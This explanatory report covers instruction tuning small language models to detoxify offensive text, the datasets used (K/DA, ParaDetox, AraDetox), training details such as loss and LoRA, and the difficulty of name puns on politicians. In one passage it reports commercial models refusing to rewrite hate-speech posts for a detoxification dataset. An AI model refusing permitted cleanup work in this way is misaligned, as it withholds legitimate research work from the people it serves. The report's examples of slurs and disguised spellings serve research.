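# Instruction tuning small language models to rewrite offensive text, and how they misread puns on public figures' names

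## What text detoxification and instruction tuning are

Text detoxification means automatically rewriting an offensive text so that it no longer offends but keeps its message. In a simple example from *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026), "I don't give a sh*t about your opinion!" becomes "I don't care about your opinion!", which removes the vulgar word but keeps the dismissal. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) classifies the task as a form of text style transfer, in which a program changes the style of a sentence, such as its tone or sentiment, without changing its content.

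A rewrite must remove the offence and keep the message, and researchers usually add that it should be fluent. Meeting only one of the first two requirements is easy, since a program could keep the whole message by returning every comment unchanged, or remove all the offence by returning a blank line. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov et al., 2025) reports that annotators followed all three requirements when writing model answers for the 2025 edition of TextDetox, an international detoxification competition. The organisers allowed minor mistakes because most of the originals were social-media posts. According to Wang's *AMEND* (2026), the requirements conflict in practice because heavy deletion tends to destroy the writer's meaning or leave a broken sentence, while cautious editing can leave subtler hostility in place.

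The practical motive for text detoxification is moderation. Social networks mostly block offensive posts. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), the web page of the previous year's competition, proposes showing the user a neutral version instead. In its examples, "he had steel b*lls too!" becomes "he was brave too!", which requires some knowledge of the idiom, and "delete the page and sh*t up" becomes "delete the page". A strict reader could object that the second rewrite removes the demand for silence as well as the rudeness.

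Some comments have no meaning left to preserve once the offensive content is removed. For the Japanese part of the 2025 data, according to Dementieva and colleagues, the annotator considered 3,488 sentences and rewrote 600. Most of the others were entirely offensive, which the organisers attributed to the source, a long-running and fully anonymous discussion site.

### Language models and instruction tuning

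Language models now do most of this rewriting. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, the unit in which it processes text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. It produces a sentence by adding one predicted token after another. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, and "small model" here means one with up to about ten billion, which can be trained on one or two graphics processors.

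According to *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), a model with only this first training selects the most probable next token, which may not lead to the response the user asked for. Given a rude forum comment, such a model might well continue with another, because rude comments tend to follow each other on forums.

Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that fine-tuning starts from the parameters that the first round produced, not from random numbers. The model therefore does not have to learn the language again.

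Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples that each consist of an instruction, an input and the desired answer. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) defines it the same way and adds that a fixed template combines the instruction and input into the model's prompt. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method became popular when two lines of work converged, one of which had put many different language tasks into a single format, in projects such as T5 and the FLAN dataset. Instruction tuning has since become standard practice.

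In detoxification, the instruction asks for a neutral version, the input is an offensive sentence, and the answer is a neutral sentence with the same content. The input and answer form a pair. In *K/DA*, Jeon, Jeong and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean model this way on pairs they had generated automatically. Researchers measure the effect of such training by comparing the tuned model with the base model, which is the same model before training on any pairs. The base model may already have gone through general instruction tuning. If so, it can attempt a rewrite when asked, and the comparison shows only what the pairs added.

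### Two uses of the word "detoxification"

Researchers also use "detoxification" to mean making a language model's own output less toxic. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) separates the two meanings when it sorts the field's datasets. Some datasets test whether a system can turn a toxic sentence into a neutral one, and others test whether a model produces toxic text when it continues a prompt. This report covers only the rewriting of a person's text.

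Detoxifying text and detoxifying a model are easy to confuse because the methods overlap. Byun and Shin (2024), in *Large Language Model Detoxification*, reduced the toxicity of models' own output with instruction tuning and with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The preference-trained versions were the least toxic. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) has a model rewrite toxic output and collects the results into a dataset that pairs toxic text with its cleaned-up version. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) combines the two jobs by rewriting toxic passages in a dataset while preserving their meaning, with the aim of making models trained on it less toxic.

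A developer may be satisfied when a chatbot declines to answer a hostile prompt, because the output is clean, but a rewriting system that declines to process a hostile comment has failed, because the writer's message is lost. The two aims can also conflict. Developers often filter toxic material out of a model's initial training text, and El Attar and colleagues warn that this may weaken the model's later ability to recognise profane or abusive expressions, which a rewriting system needs.

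### Explicit and implicit offence

Offensive text can be explicit, with words recognisable on their own as swearing or slurs, or implicit, with mockery, in-group slang or disguised spelling that a reader needs context to recognise. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) uses definitions from 2017, in which explicit abuse is "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive" and implicit abuse "does not immediately imply or denote abuse". Recognising implicit abuse requires background knowledge and inference about what the writer left unstated. Cues in the wording that help a program detect explicit abuse may not help it detect implicit abuse, and may even hinder it. The same paper cites a finding that mentions of named people and groups can improve the detection of explicit hate speech but harm the detection of implicit hate speech.

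Neither label indicates whether anyone means harm. El Attar and colleagues count "I f*cking love this movie!!" as toxic because of the profanity, although it insults nobody. They distinguish toxic language from hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as race, gender or religion. Other researchers define these terms differently.

Jeon and colleagues collected 1,000 comments from Korean online communities and had GPT-4 Turbo, a large model from OpenAI, sort them. It classified 22% as explicitly offensive, 23% as implicitly offensive and 55% as neutral. The caption to these figures describes all 1,000 comments as offensive, which cannot be right if more than half are neutral. If the percentages are shares of everything collected, about 450 comments were offensive, slightly more than half of them implicitly.

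The paper divides the implicit comments into three kinds. Disregard and mockery made up 36%, including a remark that women with small breasts do not look like women. Community slang, which is familiar inside a group but obscure outside it, made up 53%. One example is a taunt at a woman driver, with a key term that the paper translates as "Karen". The remaining 11% was disguised profanity, meaning swear words respelled to get past a filter. In a sample of this size, that is roughly 25 comments, too few to support a precise share.

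Disguised spelling works because people read by sound and shape. Jeon and colleagues list several Korean methods. One replaces the syllables of a vulgar word, *jiral*, with the Latin letters "GR", whose English names sound similar. Another builds the first syllable of an insult from "7H", which looks like the Korean character it replaces. A third inserts the digit 1 into the middle of a common swear word. According to Jeon and colleagues, such forms arise when administrators censor a term and users alter it just enough to pass. The new form then spreads until administrators censor it too. Jeon and colleagues class these spellings as implicit offence, although regulars of the forum read them as ordinary swearing. Their older source defined implicit offence as mockery that avoids slurs and profanity, and they deliberately widened the definition to include whatever trained models tend to mishandle.

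The sample suggests that implicit offence is not rare, at least on these forums. However, it covers one language and relies on one model's judgement, and such judgements depend heavily on who makes them. Data from Tatar, a Turkic language of Russia, also suggest that implicit offence is not rare. In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) had annotators grade 701 toxic social-media texts. The annotators graded 43% as only moderately toxic, and the offence in these texts was mainly implicit or indirect. Alimova, Monogov and colleagues also note that even a human reader may miss an insult without knowing the norms of the community it came from.

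Much of the field's test material leaves out implicit offence. PAN limited the 2024 competition to explicit toxicity, reasoning that sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hatred of a group are hard to rewrite so that the intent becomes harmless. The Hebrew part of the 2025 data likewise includes only comments that a model had labelled explicitly offensive. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can detoxify mockery or slang.

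### Why deleting listed words is not enough

The simplest way to detoxify a text is to delete every word that appears on a list of bad words. Dementieva and colleagues include this method as a baseline called "Delete". Their lists range from 133 entries for Hindi to 141,000 for Russian, with 3,390 for English. They attribute the differences in size to how languages form words and express toxicity. El Attar and colleagues, who use the same lists, think the sizes reflect how much material was available for each language. If so, Hindi speakers get a much poorer filter for reasons unrelated to their language.

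Deleting swear words damages sentences even when the list of words is complete. For example, "he had steel b*lls too!" becomes "he had steel too!", which no longer praises his courage. In the 2024 competition, human judges rated outputs for 100 random texts per language. PAN reports average scores, out of 1, of 0.56 for deletion, 0.77 for the best system and 0.85 for rewrites by people. The gap between deletion and human rewrites was wider in English, at 0.47 against 0.88. A fine-tuned model that the organisers supplied as another baseline averaged 0.54, slightly below deletion, so training a model alone does not guarantee a better result.

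Wang found a larger gap when comparing the masking of listed words with a system that drafts several rewrites using a four-billion-parameter model and then selects one. On 100 English sentences, masking removed every listed word but scored 0.28 overall, compared with 0.66 for the rewriting system. The overall score multiplies three measures, and the difference comes almost entirely from fluency, where masking scored 0.37 and rewriting 0.99. The fluency measure subtracts points for visible traces of deletion, so masking was bound to score poorly on it. The two methods scored nearly the same on word overlap with human rewrites, at 0.74 and 0.76. The result is therefore stronger evidence that masked text reads badly than that masking loses the meaning.

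Human rewrites are perhaps better evidence. Alimova and colleagues report that annotators reworded 607 of the 701 Tatar texts, detoxified 60 by deletion alone and combined the two methods in 34. The annotators reworded most texts partly because they followed competition guidelines that allow deletion only as a last resort. But they also had to change as little as possible, and deleting a word is often the smallest change.

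Deletion also misses whatever is not on the list. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) describes how people writing in Chinese hide insults in irony, metaphor and homophones (words that sound alike), so that the literal text contains no forbidden word. According to Dan and colleagues, paraphrase and dialect also defeat keyword lists. Maintainers can add new slang as they discover it, but on the forums that Jeon and colleagues describe, censorship prompts users to invent new variants.

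Name puns are the hardest to rewrite, because deleting the pun removes the person from the sentence, while keeping it preserves the insult. These puns alter a person's name so that it still sounds like the name but also spells an insult or accusation. For example, one Korean respelling of former President Moon Jae-in's name labels him a criminal.

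## Collecting pairs of offensive and neutral sentences

Instruction tuning needs thousands of pairs, but people who post insults online don't normally write neutral versions of them. Researchers therefore take one half of each pair from existing text and produce the other half. Most begin with an offensive comment and have a person or a language model write the neutral version. Jeon and colleagues began with neutral sentences and had a model make them offensive. Researchers can also reuse pairs collected for another purpose, which takes little effort but has so far given poor pairs.

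The starting point matters because a tuned model learns to imitate the neutral sentences in its pairs and is trained only on the kinds of offence that appear in the offensive ones. If no pair contains a politician's name, the model has to rely on what it learned before tuning to handle name puns.

### Rewrites by people

ParaDetox, which Logacheva and colleagues published in 2022, was the first large collection of this kind. It has about 12,600 pairs of English sentences, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM in the Loop* that online workers were given three separate tasks: writing neutral paraphrases of toxic sentences, checking that the paraphrases kept the meaning, and checking that they were no longer toxic. Some sentences were dropped because the workers could not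 make them harmless without losing their meaning.

People usually understand what they are rewriting, so the pairs they write tend to be consistent. When Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo score several datasets from 1 to 5, ParaDetox got 4.38 for consistency, more than any other set of pairs they tested. It got only 1.26 for implicit offensiveness. The scoring rules give low marks to sentences with well-known swear words, so this mainly means that the offence in ParaDetox is explicit and that the dataset offers few examples of mockery to train on.

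Human rewriting is expensive, and each new language needs its own annotators. For the Amharic pairs in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), annotators received guidelines and hands-on training and completed practice tasks before starting on 2,995 tweets. Each tweet had only one annotator. The Arabic pairs drew on several existing collections of abusive posts, including some in Levantine and Tunisian dialects, and on an Arabic translation of an English dataset. *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) reports that about 2,100 Arabic candidates yielded 1,181 pairs after filtering and quality control. Human-made pairs also go out of date as slang changes, and Jeon and colleagues argue that keeping annotators at work on each new wave of slurs would be prohibitively expensive.

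### Rewrites by a language model

A language model can take over the workers' part. Yuan and colleagues gave the toxic sentences from ParaDetox to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and had it carry out all three steps, producing 19,726 pairs. They then trained BART-large, an older and much smaller model, once on the human pairs and once on the machine's. Training on the human pairs gave better content preservation (0.85 against 0.70), while training on the machine's pairs gave better fluency (0.91 against 0.71). Yuan and colleagues conclude that the two versions are of comparable quality. That seems generous to the machine's pairs, since keeping the message is half the task. However, they measured content preservation by comparing numerical representations of the two sentences, which probably favours the light edits that people tend to make.

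A more serious problem is that commercial models refuse some requests involving abusive text, even requests to clean it up. In a trial with 20 toxic sentences, GPT-4o complied for 70% and GPT-4o-mini for 80%. Yuan and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini for that reason, although the difference was only two sentences.

GPT-4o-mini often refused to rewrite hate speech. The ParaDeHate dataset started with 11,905 social-media posts from four hate-speech datasets, and the model at first produced no rewrite for 4,103 of them. A second, more detailed instruction recovered 474, bringing the final dataset to 8,276 pairs. About 30% of the posts are missing, and these are probably among the worst, because the harmfulness of the content triggered the refusals.

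Subtracting the posts that the model never rewrote from the original 11,905 gives exactly 8,276, so the total doesn't account for any rewrites that failed the checks on meaning and toxicity. Either every rewrite passed, which would be surprising, or the count predates the checks.

AraDetox, from August 2026, is much larger. El-Haj took 10,500 harmful Arabic posts from ten merged older datasets and had GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite every post in Modern Standard Arabic and in the Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian dialects. This produced eight rewrites per post and 84,000 in all. The models tried again where they had refused, summarized the post or clearly changed its meaning, and a native speaker checked the new versions.

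Three other native speakers then judged all eight rewrites of 300 randomly chosen posts. They found that 87% to 93% of rewrites removed the offence and 86% to 93% preserved the meaning, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic. Some of the apparent failures to remove offence may be posts that were not offensive to begin with, for which the annotators had a separate label. Additions were more common than lost meaning. New content appeared in 12% to 18% of Gemini's rewrites and in almost a quarter of GPT-5's dialect rewrites. El-Haj considers that the additions generally supplement the message without altering it. They are still a risk in training data, because a model that learns from them may also add things the writer did not say.

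In one of the paper's examples, the retort "No, you are the dog, you pig" becomes "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner". The rewrite is polite and still answers back, but it adds a complaint about behaviour that the original didn't make.

In the 400 human-made Arabic pairs that El-Haj used for comparison, people changed 33% of the characters, while GPT-5 changed 62% in its Modern Standard Arabic versions. The dialect versions changed even more, but the models were also adapting that text to a dialect. Part of the gap arises because milder posts need less editing. Automatic classifiers rated only 10% to 11% of the originals in the human-made set as negative in tone, compared with 72% to 75% in AraDetox.

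El-Haj warns that automatic detoxification can oversanitise legitimate political expression and weaken the speaker's stance, and that a rewrite can score high on similarity and still lose the original's sarcasm, humour or target.

### Translated and repurposed data

Jeon and colleagues had two existing Korean datasets to compare with their own, and neither consists of rewrites. Both come from work on detecting abuse, where a program only has to label a comment.

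The first is K-OMG, by Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Generation of Korean Offensive Language by Leveraging Large Language Models*. It contains 10,000 items, each with a Korean tweet and a comment on it generated by GPT-3.5. Half the comments are offensive. Jeon and colleagues made pairs by treating the tweet as the neutral sentence and the offensive comment as its offensive version. But a comment rarely has the same content as the tweet it responds to. In one K-OMG item, the tweet's writer asks whether somebody should not apologise first, and the comment is that the writer should be sorry about their own face. Training on this item would teach a model to rewrite an insult about a face as a remark about apologies.

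The second dataset is a Korean machine translation of CADD, a collection of English Reddit posts with their contexts that *A Large-scale Comprehensive Abusiveness Detection Dataset with Multifaceted Labels from Reddit* (2021) introduced. Shin and colleagues count 24,200 items in it. It has the same mismatch between context and comment, and translation also damages the offensive sentences. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, the translation replaces an English racial slur with an ordinary Korean word for Black people. The sentence is still racist, but it no longer contains the word that a detoxification model should learn to remove.

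K-OMG scored 1.39 and translated CADD scored 1.46 on the five-point consistency scale, both close to the lowest possible score. Neither dataset produced a tuned model significantly better than the base model.

Human ratings seem to contradict these scores. K-OMG gets 4.17 for consistency, while K/DA gets 3.91. Jeon and colleagues, who created K/DA, call the comparison approximate because the raters received different instructions. K-OMG's raters judged relevance, meaning how well the comment suited the tweet, and an insult can suit a tweet without repeating its content.

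The K-OMG figures also appear to be the wrong ones. They match, to the second decimal, the results Shin and colleagues report for a trial version of their method, which they did not use for the final dataset. The version they did use scored 3.88 for relevance and 4.52 for offensiveness. By those scores, K-OMG is more offensive than K/DA, which scored 4.20, whereas Jeon and colleagues report the opposite. Either comparison is weak evidence, though, because the raters saw only ten comments from each version.

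### How K/DA makes neutral sentences offensive

When the neutral sentence comes first, its meaning is already known, so nobody has to decode slang to write the answer, and the tuned model learns to produce ordinary Korean rather than a machine's paraphrase. This approach also avoids comments that have no content left once the abuse is removed. The drawback is that the offensive sentences are artificial, while the tuned model will have to deal with real comments.

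Jeon and colleagues took their neutral sentences from the Topic-Based Informal Social Media Corpus, a collection of casual Korean messages on the data platform AI Hub. In the published examples, people praise the short ribs in two towns, complain about snow, hail and rain, and tell a friend that he is getting old.

The researchers collected current slang from three forums, scraping 143,754 comments from popular posts on FM Korea, 39,991 from Ilbe, and 2,223 from a DCInside page about a conservative politician. They removed duplicates, image-heavy content, and comments with fewer than four or more than 50 words, which left 92,953 comments averaging ten words. They then converted each comment into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, and used these to find the comments with the closest vectors to each neutral sentence. GPT-4 Turbo received the neutral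 sentence and these comments, and wrote an offensive version using slang from the forums. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model access to slang newer than its training data.

Retrieving too few comments produces results that lack variety, while retrieving too many brings in irrelevant ones, especially if the forums had little to say on the subject. Jeon and colleagues therefore generated five versions of each sentence, using 0, 3, 5, 7 and 9 retrieved comments, and used the filters to select among them. When GPT-4 Turbo ranked the five by implicit offensiveness, the versions with 0 or 3 comments tended to come first more often, though a good share of the top-ranked versions used 7 or 9. The strong results with 0 comments slightly weaken the case for retrieving any.

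Many of the generated sentences were unusable. Some replied to the neutral sentence instead of restating it. For example, a message about having to put on plenty of moisturiser produced the taunt that even Chanel cream would not help such an ugly face. Others were unrelated insults, and some were not offensive at all, which happened often with factual statements and requests for information.

A language model was again used to run two filters meant to catch these failures. The first checks whether the two sentences mean nearly the same thing or whether the offensive one responds to or criticises the neutral one. The second checks whether the offensive sentence contains implicit offence in the broad sense that Jeon and colleagues use, and rejects both harmless sentences and plain profanity. GPT-4 Turbo gave the scores below, on a scale from 1 to 5.

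| Stage | Share retained | Consistency | Implicit offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 3.80 | 2.33 |
| After the consistency filter | 47.89% | 4.18 | 2.09 |
| After the offensiveness filter | 63.24% | 4.06 | 2.62 |

The 63.24% is apparently a share of the sentences that passed the first filter, because the scores in that row are identical to those of the finished dataset. If so, about 30% of the generated sentences passed both filters. The first filter raised consistency but lowered offensiveness, probably because the mildest alterations keep the meaning best. The second filter raised offensiveness above its original level but slightly lowered consistency. Even so, 2.62 out of 5 is a middling score for a dataset that aims at implicit offence.

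Jeon and colleagues tried other filters and rejected most of them because they discarded too many sentences. Requiring each sentence to pass two different consistency tests raised the score only to 4.22 and kept 34.80% of the sentences. One offensiveness test reached 3.16 for implicit offence but kept 3.20%. Another consistency test lowered the score to 3.48. The model had to choose between "answer" and "arbitrary relationship", with no option for "same meaning", so it labelled good pairs as answers and the filter removed them.

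The finished dataset has 7,555 pairs. Of these, 6,055 are for training, 750 for validation (checking progress while adjusting the training) and 750 for the final test.

The quality of the pairs depends a good deal on the model that writes them. When two smaller, freely available models replaced GPT-4 Turbo, consistency fell to 3.68 for Gemma2-9B and 2.76 for Trillion-7B, a Korean-focused model. An English version of the pipeline produced 539 pairs with a consistency of 2.56, far below the 4.38 of the human-made ParaDetox, but with higher implicit offensiveness (2.27 against 1.26). One English sample pairs "My friend got to meet" a certain singer with a jeering reply that begins "Your friend met", the kind of reply the consistency filter should remove.

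The Korean pairs that passed also show that the method applies "same content" loosely. The scoring guide for consistency allows the offensive sentence to contain extra material if it adds to the offence and the overall meaning stays the same. That is reasonable for turning neutral sentences into offensive ones, but the model is trained to do the reverse. In one accepted pair, the neutral sentence says that something still bothers the writer, while the offensive one says that men, whom it calls by a slur, still bother the writer. A model trained on this pair learns to leave out who the complaint is about. In another pair, the neutral sentence asks about "the Japanese princess" and the offensive one uses a slur to ask about a Japanese person, so the model would have to guess that the person is a princess to produce the expected answer.

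### An expert audit of the K/DA pairs

Lee and colleagues needed sound K/DA pairs for their own dataset, KOTOX, which adds systematically disguised spellings to them. Annotators with expertise in Korean linguistics independently reviewed all 7,555 K/DA pairs against a ten-item rubric covering label accuracy, soundness of the language and balance of the data. They kept 2,294 pairs, or 30%.

The faults that Lee and colleagues name include semantically malformed sentences, exposed personal information, and "misaligned neutrality", which presumably means that the neutral sentence was not neutral or did not match its partner. The experts' agreement was 0.74 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, so the result reflects more than one strict reader's opinion.

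Balance was one of the criteria, so an expert could drop a good pair if the dataset already had too many like it, and the share of K/DA that is wrong may be below 70%. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the average consistency of 4.06, and it suggests that the automatic filters let many bad pairs through. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote and scored the sentences, which is weak quality control. The filters also checked only meaning and offence, not personal information, which both the everyday messages and the forum comments could have contained.

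The rejected pairs do not necessarily harm a tuned model. Jeon and colleagues trained on the full training portion, including its faults, and still got better results than with K-OMG or translated CADD.

### What the origin of the pairs means for names

To teach a model to undo a name pun, a pair needs the pun in its offensive sentence and, normally, the person's real name in its neutral one. K/DA's neutral sentences are everyday talk, so pairs about politicians are probably rare. None of the nine accepted Korean pairs that Jeon and colleagues print from their dataset names a politician. But nine pairs are too few to estimate a frequency, and the paper doesn't break the dataset down by topic. Searching the neutral sentences for politicians' names would show how common such pairs are.

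The forum comments are unlikely to fill the gap. The page about a conservative politician supplied just over 1% of the comments before cleaning. FM Korea and Ilbe may well have contributed name puns too, but the search selects comments that resemble the neutral sentence. A sentence about short ribs will seldom retrieve a comment about a former president. If GPT-4 Turbo did insert a politician into such a sentence, the consistency filter should reject the result as irrelevant.

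The pun that labels Moon Jae-in a criminal comes from KOLD, a dataset of Korean comments from YouTube and online news, rather than from K/DA's own pairs. Jeon and colleagues used KOLD only for testing, so the pun may never have appeared in their tuned model's detoxification training data.

K-OMG contains politicians' names. Shin and colleagues call the use of such names as profanity one of the main characteristics of offensive Korean, and were surprised to find it in their generated comments. In their example, a tweet asks for book recommendations and the comment replies that Moon Jae-in's supporters would not be able to read them anyway. The name is spelled normally, and the original tweet does not mention him. A model could learn from this that the name appears in insults, but not how to recognise an altered form of it or what to write in its place. Translated CADD is even less promising,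 since English-speaking Reddit users have little reason to make Korean puns.

Datasets that start from real offensive comments, as ParaDetox and AraDetox do, are more likely to contain name puns, because their source comments include political insults. Whoever writes the neutral version has to notice the pun. A Korean annotator probably would, but a language model might mistake the altered name for a typo or for somebody else's name, and the tuned model would then learn to make the same mistake.

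Starting from a neutral sentence avoids that risk because the correct name is already there. K/DA's weakness with names therefore probably comes more from the sentences it starts with than from the direction in which it works. Jeon and colleagues blame the narrow range of their neutral sentences for their model's poor results on entertainment news comments, and say more varied sentences would easily solve the problem. For name puns, the equivalent would be neutral sentences from political discussion, with politicians' names spelled normally.

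## Training a small model on the pairs

Instruction tuning trains the model to predict the neutral sentence in each pair from an instruction and the offensive sentence. The training program checks the probability the model assigns to each token of the neutral sentence and adjusts the parameters to raise those probabilities. Jeon and colleagues used no other training method.

### One training example

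Jeon and colleagues do not give the wording of their instruction, so the instruction below is only illustrative. The input and answer are a translated pair from K/DA.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Rewrite the following sentence so that it is no longer offensive but keeps its meaning. |
| Input | lol home shopping is totally a boomers thing |
| Answer | lol home shopping is totally an elderly people thing |

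In Korean, the two sentences differ in one expression. The input has *teulttak*, slang that mocks old people for their clacking dentures, and the answer has a respectful word for elders instead.

Some researchers write much longer instructions. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, give the model five numbered rules. One lists content to remove or neutralise, which includes insults, threats and "politically sensitive material", so a model that followed it literally might delete a politician's name as well as the insult. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a four-step instruction: find the toxic elements, work out the meaning, rewrite in neutral words and check the result. Its prompts also include the three training pairs whose toxic sentences are most similar to the input.

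### The loss

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted the answer. If I is the instruction, x the offensive sentence, and y₁ to y_T the T tokens of the neutral answer, then

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | I, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the answer tokens. With natural logarithms, a token that the model predicts with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0. Some papers, such as *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026), give the sum without dividing by T.

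At each position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer, even where it would have written different ones, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

The program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and the batch size is the number of pairs the program averages over before making one.

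The formula leaves out the instruction and input tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) calls this the most common choice. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model should learn to respond to prompts, and training on their tokens wastes effort and can lead the model to memorise them. Detoxification adds a stronger reason, because the prompt contains the offensive sentence and counting its tokens would train the model to write insults.

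Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention that not all researchers follow. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting the instruction's tokens too. OpenAI's fine-tuning service used to give prompt tokens a weight of 0.01, according to *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), and its documentation said that this could stabilise training when answers are short. Detoxification answers are short, often much shorter than the prompt. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports a controlled comparison on mathematics problems, with an average score of 39.4 when the prompt was counted and 38.7 when it was not. The difference is small and the task is very different, so this is weak evidence about rewriting insults.

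### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter of the model. It takes a lot of memory because the program has to store each parameter along with its gradient (the direction of the next change) and some running averages. *LoRAFusion* (2025) puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. A model with eight billion parameters would need about 128 gigabytes before processing any text.

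LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters as they are and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, to a large matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A. Their shared narrow dimension, the rank, determines the number of new parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, while a LoRA addition of rank 16 has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the method is based on the hypothesis that the changes fine-tuning makes are simple enough for such a product to represent.

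The frozen parameters need only two bytes each because they have no gradients or running averages. *LoRAFusion* gives the memory saving as nearly eightfold. By the paper's formula, the saving for the matrix above is about sevenfold at rank 16 and fivefold at rank 64.

However, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that each update took almost as long with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. They compared the two methods on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of commercial tasks, none of them detoxification. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss on unseen examples in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training only 3% to 13% as many parameters.

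For a developer with one or two processors, that is usually a worthwhile tradeoff. LoRA may also help a detoxification model retain its knowledge of politicians' names, which the pairs may seldom contain. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence that models tuned with LoRA stay closer to what they learned before tuning, whereas full fine-tuning fits the new examples more closely.

### The K/DA settings and an encoder-decoder recipe

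Jeon and colleagues tuned Ko-LLaMA3-Luxia-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Saltlux. Saltlux took Meta's Llama 3, added 17,536 Korean tokens to its vocabulary, and trained it further on about 100 gigabytes of Korean text dating up to 2023, including news, legal and medical text, and conversation. Saltlux mentions no instruction tuning of its own, so the base model in the K/DA comparison probably had little training in following instructions. Some of the tuned model's advantage over it may therefore come from learning to follow a rewriting request.

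Jeon and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size, and chose 0.0002 and 4. At that batch size, one pass through the 6,055 training pairs takes about 1,514 updates. Training on two A100 GPUs took six GPU hours per dataset, or about three hours if both GPUs ran throughout.

The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers used LoRA or full fine-tuning. They probably used LoRA, though the evidence isn't conclusive. In tests by O'Neill and colleagues, the best learning rate was about 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. The K/DA rate is a fifth of the LoRA value but almost seven times the full fine-tuning value, which would be a surprising result for a search using full fine-tuning. Limited memory also makes LoRA more likely, since two A100s have 80 or 160 gigabytes in total, depending on the version.

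The paper also omits the number of training passes, and too many can do harm. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes, the loss on unseen examples began to rise and the models became worse at following general instructions, while their answers on the task did not improve.

Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, used an encoder-decoder model, mT0-XL, for that year's TextDetox competition. Its encoder processes the whole offensive sentence and its decoder writes the answer, so the loss covers only the answer without any need to leave out prompt tokens. Llama models, by contrast, process the prompt and answer as one continuous text.

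| | K/DA model | mT0-XL model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 3.7 billion |
| Starting point | Korean version of Llama 3 | mT0-XL, already tuned for detoxification |
| Training pairs | 6,055, all Korean | 4,200 in 15 languages |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Pairs per update | 4 | 4 |
| Passes | Not reported | 3 |
| Processor time | 6 hours on A100s | About 1 hour on an H100 |

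People wrote 3,600 of the mT0-XL pairs, 400 in each of nine languages. Lai-Lopez and colleagues made the other 600, in six more languages, by inserting known toxic words into template sentences. These template-based pairs can teach a model to remove listed words, but they do little to teach it to recognise mockery.

They also marked every word that appeared on a list of toxic terms and used the prompt to direct the model's attention to those words. A separate classifier checked each rewrite, and the model tried again if the result was still rated toxic. The system came ninth in the competition, with a combined score of 0.612 out of 1. It turned "You're an idiot" into "You're wrong", but shortened "You're a bitch and you know it" to "You know it", which leaves "it" with nothing to refer to. A name pun would normally go unmarked, because word lists seldom include altered names.

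### What the loss rewards

The neutral rewrite in a pair usually repeats most of the offensive sentence, so a model can predict most of the rewrite's tokens by copying. Tuning teaches the model to copy by default and to replace or drop a few words. A good rewrite requires roughly this, which is one reason a few thousand pairs are enough to train a usable model.

A model that copies from its input can also copy the offensive words. Abdollah Pour, Farinneya and colleagues (2023), in *COUNT*, point out that the usual loss encourages the neutral answer but doesn't specifically penalize reproducing the toxic input. They used BART, which was originally trained to reconstruct damaged text and so already tended strongly to return its input.

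The loss indirectly discourages the model from copying a slur, because any probability given to the slur is unavailable to the correct token. But the loss depends only on the correct token's probability, so if the model gives that token 0.6, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.4 goes to a slur or to a harmless synonym. In the home-shopping sentence, "senior citizens" would be penalized as much as the original insult.

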